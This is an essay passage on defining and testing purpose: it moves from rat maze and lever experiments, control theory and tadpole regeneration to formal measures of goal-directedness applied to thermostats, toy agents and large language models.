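A rat can satisfy both kinds of definition, but they need different experiments. The experimenter can test for different acts by leaving the maze unchanged and watching whether the rat varies its route, but has to change the maze to test for persistence. In the table, the marble's classification under Sommerhoff and Nagel is disputed because Nagel's independence condition grew out of Sommerhoff's work, and Bedau's counterexamples may undermine both accounts.

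| Case | Braithwaite | Sommerhoff | Nagel | McShea | Flint | Different acts in one environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marble in a bowl | yes | disputed | disputed | yes, to a degree | yes | no |
| Thermostat | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Clockwork mouse with a cam | barely | no | no | no | no | yes, if the observer ignores the cam |
| Rat in an open maze | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes, if it varies its route |
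| Person | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

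## Experiments that test for purpose in living things

Much of the experimental work on purpose in rats uses a lever instead of a maze. When a hungry rat in a small chamber pushes the lever down, a switch closes and a food pellet drops into a tray. The rat may use either paw or its nose. The psychologist B. F. Skinner, who designed the apparatus, counted all these movements as the same response. In *The Behavior of Organisms* (1938), he called such a class of movements an "operant". The movements in an operant share an effect on the environment, here closing the switch, but may otherwise differ.

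An operant is therefore a functional class in Churchman's sense, and if one rat can perform all the movements, the class is also teleological. A rat that sometimes presses with its left paw and sometimes with its nose, in the same chamber and when equally hungry, meets all four of Churchman and Ackoff's requirements. Skinner nevertheless rejected talk of purpose. In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), he argued that an animal acts because of the consequences that followed similar acts in the past, not because of the consequences to come.

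This explains how the class of movements came about, and it is compatible with the 1950 definition, which does not require a later event to cause an act. Skinner could have called the rat purposive in that sense without giving up any of his views. He and Churchman would disagree about a rat that has only ever used its left paw. Its presses still form an operant, since the switch would register a press made by any movement, but Churchman would want evidence that the rat can press in another way.

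The rat presses the lever in different ways, but as with the rat's turns in the maze, this variety doesn't show which of the presses' common effects the rat is pursuing. The experimenter chose the closing of the switch as the effect to record, but the rat might be pressing for the lever's click.

### Swimming a maze and running it

Many early psychologists thought that a rat learns a maze as a chain of movements, in which the feeling of each movement (kinaesthesis) sets off the next. Curtis (1936), in *The Effect of Floor Cues upon the Mastery of the Unit-alike Maze*, describes an experiment by Harvey Carr and John Watson that supported this view. They trained rats in a maze of long parallel alleys, then removed the middle section, which shortened every alley but kept the order of turns the same. The rats tended to run too far and hit the end walls.

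In 1930, D. A. Macfarlane of the University of California tested the theory by changing the movements instead of the distances. He trained rats to swim through a flooded maze to food, then put in a raised floor so they had to go through on foot. A chain of swimming strokes is no use on a solid floor, but the rats still took the correct turns. They had learned a route, which has to be described functionally, and they could follow it with different movements.

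The two results are compatible, because a rat may run a fixed distance along each alley out of habit but still remember the order of turns in a form that does not depend on how it moves its legs.

Macfarlane's experiment does not quite meet the different-acts criterion, because the rats' act changed when he changed the circumstances. Rats in deep water had to swim, and rats on the raised floor had to walk or run, so neither condition gave them two ways to reach the food. A maze with a flooded lane beside a dry one, both leading to the food, would have tested the criterion directly.

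### Twelve paths and a lamp

Edward Tolman thought that rats learn where things are, but he and his colleagues realized that their definition of an expectation did not require this. Under that definition, a rat expects food at a place if, when hungry, it runs down the path on which it was trained, which a rat with only a fixed habit would also do. In *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946) therefore proposed a new definition, under which a rat expects food at a place if, when the trained path is blocked and other paths are open, it takes the one that points directly there.

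They then had to find out whether any rats meet this definition.

1. They trained 56 rats to cross a round table, run through a walled alley, and follow one left turn and two right turns to a food box. A 5-watt lamp behind the box was the only light in the room. By the end of training, each rat had made the full run five times.
2. On the next day, they blocked the alley and removed the rest of the route. In its place they fixed twelve six-foot paths around the table, 10° apart, with six shorter ones where the room was too small.
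3. They let each rat explore until it ran to the end of a path.

Three rats made no choice within six minutes. Nineteen of the other 53 took path 6, which ended four inches from where the entrance to the food box had been. If the rats had chosen at random among the twelve long paths, about four would have taken it. Nine percent of the rats took one of the two paths closest to the original alley, so few were running as near as possible to the old route.

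Most of the rats did not take the short cut, and some of those that did may have been running towards the lamp. Tolman and colleagues replied that the lamp looked nearly the same from paths 5 and 7 as from path 6, but only five rats took either path. This reasonably answers the claim that the rats had learned to respond to a particular view of the lamp, but it answers less well the claim that they used the lamp as a beacon, because a rat heading for a beacon would choose the path that led closest to it. Wilson and Wilson (2018), in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, repeated the design with people in a virtual maze. Without distinctive cues near the goal, the participants did not choose the most direct corridor. Kim (2022), in *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*, reviews follow-up studies of the 1946 maze and knows of no psychology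 textbook that mentions them.

Even if we accept the result, the experiment varied the circumstances as well as the act. On the test day the rats could take any of 18 paths, but at most one pointed at the food's old position, so they never had two good routes to choose between.

A study of climbing rats comes closer to meeting the different-acts criterion. *Horizontal biases in rats' use of three-dimensional space* reports how rats got around a symmetrical barrier between them and their goal on a vertical pegboard. They could move up first or sideways first. With the same barrier in the same place, they started sideways on 39 of 60 outward trips and upward on 21. But the definition requires that one individual can perform both acts, and these totals combine several rats, some of which might always have gone sideways and others always up.

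An animal's first detour around a barrier is the most informative, because by the tenth trial the animal may be repeating a fixed route. According to *The detour paradigm in animal cognition*, a review of such studies, most experimenters tested each animal repeatedly, and many found that the animals improved.

### Detours and conditioning

In an earlier experiment, Tolman and his colleague C. H. Honzik gave rats three routes to food, X, Y and Z. X and Y joined into a shared last stretch, while Z reached the food separately. When rats ran along X and found the shared stretch blocked, they went back to the junction and usually chose Z rather than Y, although they had not tried Y since the block appeared. Tolman thought that conditioning could not explain this.

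Bouchekioua, Molet and Craddock (2010), in *Tolman et le Conditionnement Pavlovien*, argue that the rats could learn to avoid Y through associations, without any sudden insight. During training, the rats associated both X and Y with the shared stretch. They then associated the shared stretch with the block, which connected Y with the block. Brain models offer another possible mechanism. *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model* reports that 40 simulated animals, which learned the layout of this maze and planned their paths through it, made the same pattern of choices as the rats.

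The detour counts as persistence whatever mechanism produces it. Conditioning is an alternative to Tolman's idea of a map in the rat's brain, but it is compatible with the claim that the rat was pursuing the food.

### Making the food worthless

A detour shows that an animal can change its route, but not whether it would still make the journey if the food were no longer worth having.

Bouchekioua and colleagues describe a test for purpose in rats that Tolman published in 1932. He trained the rats to go through a white curtain, which led to a food compartment, and to avoid a black one, which led to a dead end and an electric shock. He then put them in the food compartment by hand and shocked them there. His theory predicted that they would now refuse to run, but they ran from the start of the maze to the compartment exactly as before. In a second test, he shocked them at the end of a run.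 They hesitated on the next trial, received another shock, and after that would not leave the start.

Tolman conceded that conditioning explained these results better than his own theory. But his first test had a weakness, because the shock made a place dangerous without making the food less desirable. An experimenter had also carried the rats to the compartment by hand, so they may have learned little about reaching it through the curtain.

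In 1981, the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published an experiment that changed the value of the food itself, a method called outcome devaluation.

1. Each rat learns to press a lever for one kind of pellet, either sugar or a mixed food. It also receives the other kind free, whatever it does.
2. The experimenters remove the lever. They give half of the rats the kind of pellet they had earned, followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which makes them ill. The other half receive the injection after the free kind. Rats come to reject a food that illness has followed.
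3. The experimenters put the lever back but deliver no pellets, and count how often each rat presses.

Rats that had developed an aversion to the earned pellets pressed less than rats that had developed an aversion to the free ones. Both groups had been ill and had developed an aversion to a food they used to eat in the chamber. They differed only in whether they had earned that food by pressing.

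The experimenters withheld the pellets in the last step because a rat that pressed and received a disgusting pellet could learn from this to stop, which Skinner's principle would easily explain. The principle less easily explains why the rat pressed less in the actual experiment, because the rat had liked every pellet that followed a press at the time it received it. To press less, the rat had to combine two things it had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now bad.

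Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt had raised the value of an outcome in a similar way in the 1940s. During training, their rats were neither hungry nor thirsty, and ran a Y-shaped maze with food at the end of the left arm and water at the end of the right. They then made some of the rats hungry and the rest thirsty. On the next trial, the hungry rats mostly went left and the thirsty ones mostly right.

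These tests can show whether behaviour depends on the value of its outcome, which variety of means does not show. The clockwork mouse with a cam has two routes to the food box, but it would run to a box of poisoned food just as often. A rat that can press a lever in only one way can still stop pressing when the food loses its value.

A thermostat does not pass the devaluation test. Its owner can stop the furnace at once by turning the dial from 20 °C down to 16 °C, even if the thermostat has never been in an overheated room, but this directly changes the setting that controls the furnace. Adams and Dickinson left the lever unchanged and altered the rat's response to the food at a time when it could not press, and the change carried over to pressing. A thermostat has no record that its furnace produces heat, so exposure to heat elsewhere could not teach it anything that would affect whether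 it runs the furnace.

### Making the act unnecessary

Contingency degradation leaves the food as valuable as before but removes the advantage of acting. In 1980, the psychologist Lynn Hammond used it with thirsty rats and a lever. At first, a rat that pressed within a given second had a 0.05 probability of receiving water, and a rat that did not press received none. Hammond then also gave water with a probability of 0.05 in seconds without a press. The usual measure of contingency is

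Δ*P* = *P*(water | press) − *P*(water | no press)

which was 0.05 at first and 0.05 − 0.05 = 0 after the change. The rats pressed much less.

Water still followed a press exactly as often as before, so the efficiency of pressing, in Ackoff's sense, had not changed. But the rat would now have received just as much water without pressing. Under Singer's condition that a producer must be necessary for its product, pressing had produced water in the first schedule but only preceded it in the second. The rats' behaviour also differed according to whether pressing was necessary for the water.

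Free rewards can reduce pressing for another reason, however. The control theorist William Powers supposed that a rat keeps its total rate of food at a level of its own. On this view, set out by Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, if the rat keeps its food at *r* pellets a minute, has to press *n* times for each pellet, and receives *d* free pellets a minute, then

presses per minute = *n*(*r* − *d*)

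With *n* = 10 and *r* = 3, the rat presses 30 times a minute when there is no free food, 20 times when one pellet a minute is free, and not at all when three are. Every tenth press would still bring a pellet in each case, so the rat presses less because it already has enough, not because pressing has lost its effect.

A drop in pressing does not by itself show that the rat has detected a change in contingency, because a rat that was full would also press less. A better test uses two levers, one that brings sugar and one that brings grain. Free sugar reduces pressing on the sugar lever more than on the grain lever, whereas fullness should reduce pressing on both. A defender of Powers could answer that the rat controls its intake of each food separately. To exclude that, an experimenter would have to keep the total amount of sugar the same and change only whether it depends on pressing.

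### When pressing becomes a habit

Adams found in 1982 that the effect of devaluing a reward depends on training. After food pellets became associated with illness, rats that had earned 100 of them by pressing a lever pressed less, but rats that had earned 500 pressed about as often as rats that still liked the pellets. Psychologists call the second group's pressing a habit. They call an act "goal-directed" only if it depends on its outcome and on how much the animal currently values that outcome.

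This result is awkward for the different-acts criterion, which counts an animal as purposive if it has several means to one outcome in one environment. An overtrained rat that still presses the lever sometimes with a paw and sometimes with its nose would meet the criterion, yet it would be working for food that it would refuse to eat. One can keep the definition by saying that the rat is purposive about moving the lever and no longer about getting food. That seems a reasonable description, but the experimenter has to devalue the food to arrive at it, because watching how the rat presses would not be enough.

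Long training does not always produce habits, even in rats. Yutaka Kosaki and Dickinson reported in 2010 that rats trained on a single response became insensitive to devaluation, while rats trained for just as long on two responses, each for a different food, remained sensitive. Having a choice seems to keep an act sensitive to the value of its outcome. However, these rats chose between different outcomes, while Churchman and Ackoff's criterion concerns different ways of reaching the same outcome.

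It has been hard to show that long training makes people's actions habitual. Elizabeth Tricomi, Bernard Balleine and John O'Doherty reported this effect in 2009. They trained people to press keys for snacks, then let them eat one of the snacks until they were tired of it. People trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, but people trained for three days kept pressing. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), by Sanne de Wit and colleagues, reports five experiments that failed to produce such habits, including one closely modelled on the 2009 study. Four laboratories then ran a joint study with a plan registered in advance, and Eva Pool and colleagues reported in 2022 that the amount of training had no overall effect. An exploratory analysis suggested that it mattered for people under little stress, while people under more stress behaved habitually from the start.

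These failures do not show that people have no habits. A few days of pressing keys is very little practice compared with years of driving home by the same road, and people in a laboratory may think about what the experimenter has just changed. In a 2019 study by Robert Hardwick and colleagues, people practised which key to press for each symbol, then learned a new key for some of the symbols. With enough time they pressed the new key, but when they had to answer very quickly, they often pressed the old one. So the same act can pass or fail a test of purpose depending on how long the person has to prepare it.

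In a 2025 study of mice, *A dual-pathway architecture for stress to disrupt agency and promote habit*, Jacqueline Giovanniello and colleagues found that mice with a recent history of chronic stress became insensitive to devaluation after an amount of training that left other mice sensitive. They traced the change to two pathways from the amygdala to the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps to select actions. Stress weakens the pathway that supports learning what an action leads to, and activates the one that promotes habits. This agrees with the exploratory result in people, which still needs a study designed to test it.

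In the other study, Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues recorded dopamine, a chemical that nerve cells use to signal, while mice learned to go left or right according to a sound. In one part of the striatum, the signal depended on how unexpected the movement was, not on the value of the reward. It strengthened whichever movement the mouse repeatedly made after each sound. The researchers concluded that a mouse could not learn from this signal which movement brings a reward, but that the signal could make an already successful movement more stable. If they are right, part of the brain learns to repeat movements without information about what the movements are for.

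### Disturbing what an animal controls

Devaluation begins with an outcome the experimenter has chosen, such as a pellet. Powers wanted a way to discover the outcome as well. In his view, organisms act to keep something they perceive in a particular state, and an observer can identify it by trying to change it. He called this the test for the controlled quantity.

1. Guess which variable the animal or person is keeping steady.
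2. Work out how much a disturbance would change that variable if nothing opposed it.
3. Apply the disturbance. If the variable changes about as much as expected, the guess was wrong. If it changes far less, look for the action that is cancelling the disturbance.
4. Stop the individual from sensing the variable, and check that the control disappears.

Powers demonstrated the method with people at a computer screen. A person held a stick that moved a bar of light up and down. The computer added a slowly varying random disturbance to the stick's effect on the bar. The person could see the bar but had no other information about the disturbance. A run lasted about a minute.

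People asked to keep the bar level with the centre of the screen held it there to within about 2% of the full scale. The stick's movements were nearly a mirror image of the disturbance, and the correlation between the two was normally above 0.99. The correlation between the bar and the stick was normally below 0.1, so an experimenter who looked only for correlations would conclude that the bar had almost no influence on what the person did, although it was the person's only source of information.

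Powers then asked people to hold the bar at another position of their choice, and they did this equally well. In another run, they moved it in a slow rhythm of their own. Without a disturbance, the stick and the bar moved in the same rhythm. A disturbance made the stick's movements irregular, but the bar kept its rhythm. The main point of psychologist Richard Marken's foreword to Powers's collection *Living Control Systems* is that organisms get consistent results in an inconsistent world only because their actions vary.

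For the next demonstration, Powers changed the connection between the stick and the bar so that moving the stick had three times as much effect near the edges of the screen as at the centre. Most people did not notice the change and controlled the bar as well as before. A graph of the stick's position against the disturbance was now a curve. The curve's shape came from the computer's program, so it would have been a mistake to read it as a law of human behaviour.

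The full test needs more than one candidate, so Powers put four bars on the screen, each with its own disturbance. The stick moved all of them, two in one direction and two in the other. He asked people to choose one bar and hold it steady. To find out which it was, he compared the variance he observed in each bar, *V*ₒ, with the variance he expected if the stick and the disturbance had acted on it independently, *V*ₑ:

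*S* = 1 − √(*V*ₑ / *V*ₒ)

A bar that nobody is controlling has an *S* near 0. For the chosen bar, *S* was typically between −4 and −9, so it moved only a fifth to a tenth as much as expected. For the other three bars, *S* was between −1 and 1 on short runs. When Powers covered the chosen bar with a strip of cardboard, the person lost control of it. Covering the others made no difference.

Finally, he asked people to hold some other aspect of the display steady. Most were baffled at first, but eventually saw that they could, for instance, keep two bars level with each other while both wandered up and down. He counted 16 aspects that a person could control with the one stick, though only one at a time.

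The fourth step of the test excludes the marble in its bowl, which was a difficult case for Nagel. The marble opposes a push but does not sense its position, so the experimenter has no sensor to block. A thermostat passes because insulating its metal strip from the room stops it from controlling the temperature.

Powers accepts that simple control systems are purposive, and defines purposive systems as those that control their input. He reasons that a control system contains a reference state, or "reference signal", and that "purpose" is another name for this signal in an organism. He rejects the charge that this treats people like machines. He argues that the machine imitates the person, because the engineers who built the first control devices had to study how human operators did the job. The one difference he sees is that an organism sets its own reference, whereas a user sets a thermostat's.

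By Churchman and Ackoff's criterion, a person holding a single bar steady is only a regulator, because each value of the disturbance requires one position of the stick, and the person moves the stick there. People could push the stick with either hand, but Powers recorded only its angle. With four bars, the person has 16 possible ends, and each end has one correct stick position at any moment. Ackoff's 1971 classification has no category for this combination of many ends with one means to each, just as it has none for a heating system with a night setting.

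### Tadpoles with misplaced faces

Living tissue can also correct errors in its own shape. In 2012, Laura Vandenberg, Dany Adams and Michael Levin of Tufts University published a study in which they disturbed the development of the face in frog embryos, producing tadpoles with misshapen jaws and misplaced gill arches. They photographed and measured these parts over the following months and found that both came close to their normal shape and arrangement. Some structures moved in directions that they do not take in normal development, so the tissue was not merely repeating its usual movements from the wrong starting point. Vandenberg and colleagues suggested that each structure somehow measures its position relative to its neighbours and adjusts it.

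Levin describes such cases as the pursuit of a goal, often citing James's idea of a fixed end with varying means. He holds that groups of cells have a target shape and work to get closer to it, and that biologists should ask how well the cells do this instead of assuming that only brains have goals.

A complete mechanical explanation of the tissue's behaviour would not settle whether the tissue has a goal, just as it does not for a thermostat. Critics can say that chemical signals between neighbouring cells explain everything the tissue does, and a later Tufts study by Kaylinnette Pinet and colleagues (2019) supports an explanation of this kind. It confirmed that tadpoles correct facial defects and found that they do so by remodelling their cartilage, with increased activity in genes for enzymes that break down tissue.

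The better objection is that unusual paths alone cannot show that the tissue has a target, since a marble pushed up the side of a bowl also takes an unusual path back. The tadpoles also do not meet the different-acts criterion, because each one corrects its face once, from one starting point, and nobody has shown that the same tadpole could have done it in two ways. The experiment is closer to the first half of Powers's test. The researchers disturbed a variable and something opposed the disturbance, but they did not identify what senses the position of a jaw or show that the correction stops without that sensor. Tadpoles also have brains, and another study from Levin's laboratory found that frog embryos without a brain develop abnormal muscles and nerves, so one cannot assume that the face corrects itself without the brain's help.

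If an experimenter cuts off a flatworm's head and tail, the middle piece has no brain, but it still grows a new head at the front and a new tail at the back. Levin and his colleagues briefly exposed such pieces to a chemical that blocks the channels that carry signals between neighbouring cells, and some of them grew a head at each end. When the researchers later cut the two-headed worms in plain water, the middle pieces again grew two heads, although their genes were unchanged. The treatment had a lasting effect on what the tissue regrows after an injury, much as turning a thermostat's dial changes the temperature to which it returns a room.

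## Measures of goal-directedness for artificial agents

Artificial systems are easier to test for goal-directedness than rats because researchers can run a program thousands of times from the same starting state, rearrange its surroundings, and work out what a perfect pursuer of some goal would have done in its place. Since 2018, several groups have used these advantages to develop ways of calculating goal-directedness, though their methods give different results for thermostats. They use "agent" for a system that acts to achieve a goal, and "policy" for the rule that gives the probability of each of its acts in each situation.

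### Predicting behaviour from a rule or from a goal

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compared two ways of predicting what a system will do. A device description is a rule from inputs to outputs, such as "if the room is below 20 °C, run the furnace". An agent description names a goal, such as "keep the room near 20 °C", and predicts the act that serves it best, much as someone taking Dennett's intentional stance would. The method takes in only a record of what the system received and did. Let *M*d be the probability that all the device descriptions together gave to the observed acts, and *M*g the probability that the agent descriptions gave them. For an observer who starts out thinking the two kinds equally likely,

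P(agent) = *M*g / (*M*g + *M*d)

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving round a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device rule could use only what was in the square ahead and the triangle's last move. These inputs allow 24 circumstances and about 280 trillion possible rules. The agent descriptions had four possible goals, one for each balloon, and allowed for mistakes.

When the triangle ran in circles, or turned whenever it met a wall, the device descriptions gave its path a far higher probability than the agent descriptions did. When it went straight to a balloon, the agent descriptions gave its path a probability about 940 times higher. The ratio was about 98,000 for a clumsy path that took 66 steps to a distant balloon instead of 36. That path was stronger evidence of agency because it was long and hard to reproduce with a simple rule. On another path, the triangle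 headed for one balloon and then turned away to another, and it counted as an agent only if the calculation allowed for a change of goal.

Orseau and colleagues put the thermostat on a "knife edge" because its rule and its goal are about equally simple to state. Their formulas for the grid show how close the balance is. For example, a thermostat might take ten readings, five cold and five warm, and respond correctly each time.

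1. The device calculation estimates separately what the thermostat does in each circumstance. In the cold, it gives the first correct act a probability of 1/2, then 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6 as the evidence builds up. These multiply to 1/6. The warm readings give another 1/6, so *M*d is 1/36, or 0.028.
2. The agent calculation estimates only how reliably the thermostat pursues its goal. Its probabilities run from 1/2 up to 10/11 and multiply to 1/11.
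3. The agent calculation also has to spread its probability over the possible goals. With three of them (a room near 20 °C, as hot as possible, or as cold as possible), *M*g is about 0.031.

The probability that the thermostat is an agent is then 0.52. If the observer considers only the first goal, it rises to 0.77. With three goals and a hundred readings, it is 0.90. The thermostat is the same in each case, so the probability partly reflects which goals the observer considers and how many readings the observer takes.

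The method can also count a purely reactive system as an agent. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which can play well without search by turning a board directly into a move. "It wants to win" is a much shorter description of the network than the huge list of numbers needed to describe its workings in full. By the same reasoning, the lookup table for tic-tac-toe and the search program that filled it would get the same probability, since they produce the same record of play.

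### Changing what an act does

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) proposed that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. They argued that a record of actual behaviour is not enough to identify one, using the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock does not block the pipe in order to stop the water, and it would be no different if the pipe were wider.

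In one example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three icy squares. It heads left or right, but slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Heading right therefore gets the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and heading left with a probability of 0.3. If the mouse slipped three times in four, heading left would be the better way to reach the right square.

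The method uses the results of experiments on a causal model, a map of which variables influence which, to identify the decisions and goals in the model.

1. Change one feature of the mouse's world, such as the slipperiness of the ice, keep everything else fixed, and let the mouse learn about the change over many trials. See whether its policy changes.
2. Repeat the change after making the mouse's movements have no effect on anything. If its policy still responds, it was not responding because of what its movements achieve.
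3. Make the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse stops adapting to the ice, its position mattered to it only as a means to the cheese.

The third step gives an experimental way to separate ends from means, which Scheffler's cat at the mousehole showed to be difficult.

Kenton and colleagues also consider a heater that someone has altered to cool the room. An ordinary thermostat would still switch it on in the cold and make the room colder, so they do not count the thermostat alone as an agent. They do count the thermostat together with its design process as one, because its designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the heater. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), since the training process adapts but the finished policy usually does not. AlphaGo's policy network would therefore generally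 fail this test on its own. Ashby's homeostat would probably pass without its designer, because it steps through new settings when someone reverses one of its connections.

This counterfactual comes close to the demand for alternative means, because a system can change its act when the old one stops working only if it has another act to perform. The test also excludes the clockwork mouse with a cam, whose two routes do not depend on which one leads to food. But the alternatives need not work in the same environment. To prove that their procedure finds the right decisions and goals, Kenton and colleagues assume that an agent ranks its decision rules in a fixed order and always uses the first of any that are equally good. Such an agent could turn left every day in a maze where turning right would work just as well. It would satisfy their definition without showing the variety that Churchman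 and Ackoff looked for.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) found a weakness in the policy-change test. Suppose a mouse sees where the cheese is and runs towards it. A researcher can treat the cheese's position as an input to a fixed policy, or as a feature of the world to which the policy adapts. The test classifies the mouse as an agent only under the second description, although the mouse is the same. MacDermott and colleagues therefore returned to prediction and replaced the yes-or-no answer with a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG.

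The calculation takes in a policy, a set of situations and a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how well it meets the supposed goal. For each level of success, it builds the most random policy that would achieve that level, so that it assumes nothing about the system beyond the goal. For one choice among *n* acts, the model gives act *d* in situation *s* the probability

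*p*ᵦ(*d* | *s*) = exp(*β* *U*(*d*, *s*)) / the sum of exp(*β* *U*) over all *n* acts

where *U* is the expected utility and *β* measures how strongly the choice depends on it. The score is

MEG = the largest value, over all *β*, of the average of log *p*ᵦ(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*)

The average covers the situations the system meets and the acts it performs. The second term is what blind guessing would achieve, so a system that acts at random scores 0. The measure sums the terms over a series of decisions.

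In the two-action example, the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can see it. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it −1. The mouse runs towards the cheese 80% of the time.

1. The model fits best when it also gives a probability of 0.8 to running towards the cheese, which happens when *β* is log 2, because 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8.
2. The average log probability is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50.
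3. Guessing gives log ½ = −0.69.
4. The score is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always runs towards the cheese scores 0.69, the highest score possible with two actions. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score, because its behaviour is just as predictable from where the cheese is. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could instead give the second mouse a negative score.

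A thermostat that runs the furnace exactly when the room is cold also scores 0.69 per decision. By this measure it is as goal-directed as a perfect mouse. If it decides once a minute and every decision matters, its total for an hour could reach about 42, so totals are not comparable between systems that make different numbers of decisions.

The range of situations tested can greatly change the score. Suppose a furnace has jammed and runs all the time. If every reading in the test is cold, the jammed furnace does the right thing every time and also scores 0.69. If 80% of the readings are cold, it scores 0.19, the same as the imperfect mouse, and if half are cold, it scores 0. The test exposes the fault only if it includes some warm readings. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early difference takes them into different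 situations.

A goal-directedness score depends on which goals researchers consider. Any deterministic policy gets the highest score if the "goal" is to perform exactly the actions it performs. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would reveal little. But the score may be misleadingly low if researchers leave out the outcome a system is really pursuing.

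One test of the measure used a windy grid where the aim was to reach a corner without going over a cliff. The best policy for reaching a target region of one square scored 37.8. The best policies for regions of two, three and four squares scored 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. A larger region is generally easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence of goal-directedness. When a computer searched for the utility function that best fitted each policy, the scores stayed between 32 and 36, because the policies always headed for the nearest squares and so fitted a narrower goal.

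This creates a problem for the different-acts criterion, as the example of a rat in a maze shows. The maze has three equally long corridors, and the rat always chooses one that leads to food.

| Corridors that lead to food | Score for getting food |
|---|---|
| One | log 3 = 1.10 |
| Two | log 1.5 = 0.41 |
| Three | log 1 = 0 |

The bottom row is the open maze from which Churchman and Ackoff's definition began. The rat has three means to one end but scores zero, because a rat choosing at random would also reach the food. When two corridors lead to food, a rat that varies between them and a rat that always goes left both score 0.41. Allowing goals such as "take the left corridor" raises the inflexible rat's score to 1.10, while a rat that uses both corridors equally still scores 0.41.

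MacDermott and colleagues regard the score as the amount of evidence that certain variables provide, and a low score as a lack of evidence, so they would not say that the inflexible rat has more purpose. The zero is correct on that reading, because success in the open maze is no evidence that the rat cares about food.

### Separating unwillingness from inability

A program may fail at a task because it cannot do it or because it does not use the abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to tell these apart. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

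GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result with the system's abilities − random result)

A system that does as well as its abilities allow scores 1, even if its result is poor. For example, suppose two randomly chosen blocks make a tower 15 cm high, and a model's measuring skill would allow it to build one of 17 cm. If the model builds one of 16 cm, it scores 0.5.

The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and a model could measure each one any number of times, with a typical error of about 10%. There were four main tasks.

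| Task | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the highest tower from two of them |
| Cognitive effort | Given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers of roughly equal height |
| Plan and execute | Choose the same kind of arrangement and build it, despite interference |
| Combined | Do all of this without being given the heights |

The interference replaced one action in five with a random one and gave the model an irrelevant Wikipedia passage just as often.

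To estimate what a model could do, the researchers tested each of its abilities separately. They asked it only to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 choices by a builder who made errors of that size and picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. They treated the other tasks similarly, testing whether a model could think of arrangements, evaluate them, pick the best and build a specified tower.

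A study in March and April 2025 tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs for each task and each number of blocks from three to five. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, though both seemed to fall slightly short when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and continued without doing so.

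Goal-directedness scores differed from ordinary performance. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high on it because they built about as well as they had in the separate building test. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect builders in that test but did no better than the others in the full task, so their scores were lower. The order of the models was roughly the same across all four tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to the level of its estimated ability.

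To check whether a long conversation itself made the models worse at measuring, the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to organise the task themselves, so length alone does not explain the shortfall. Poor planning also seems unlikely to explain it, because the records nearly always showed the correct plan of measuring first and then comparing arrangements.

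Other goals are harder to exclude. Developers may train models to keep their answers short or finish promptly, so a model that measures once may, like the hurried cook, be trading accuracy for speed. Its low score would then show that it gives less weight to the tower, not that it has less purpose overall. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their claim to the goal in the prompt.

A working thermostat would score 1 on this measure. Its dial sets its task, and it always uses its one ability for that task. It cannot choose between measuring once and measuring twice, so a score of 1 means much less for a thermostat than for a language model.

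### Tests from 2026

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, to move one step at a time to a goal square on a grid it could see in full. They compared its moves with the best possible ones on grids from 7 to 15 squares wide. The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but reflecting or rotating a grid made no significant difference.

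In one set of grids, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one of them held a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% on matching grids without a key. At least 4% of runs therefore reached the goal without the key, so the model did not depend entirely on the path with the key.

This is nearly an experiment on different acts in one environment, but percentages pooled over many runs do not show that the model took both paths in the same grid. The model also chose its words partly at random, so some of the variety may be like that of the thermostat with a Geiger counter. Its moves towards the useless key are easier to interpret. It seems to have treated keys as worth having even when they were not a means to anything. In other grids, where the model had no door to open, it still took the key in 17%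 of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When it needed the key to open a door in its way, it succeeded every time.

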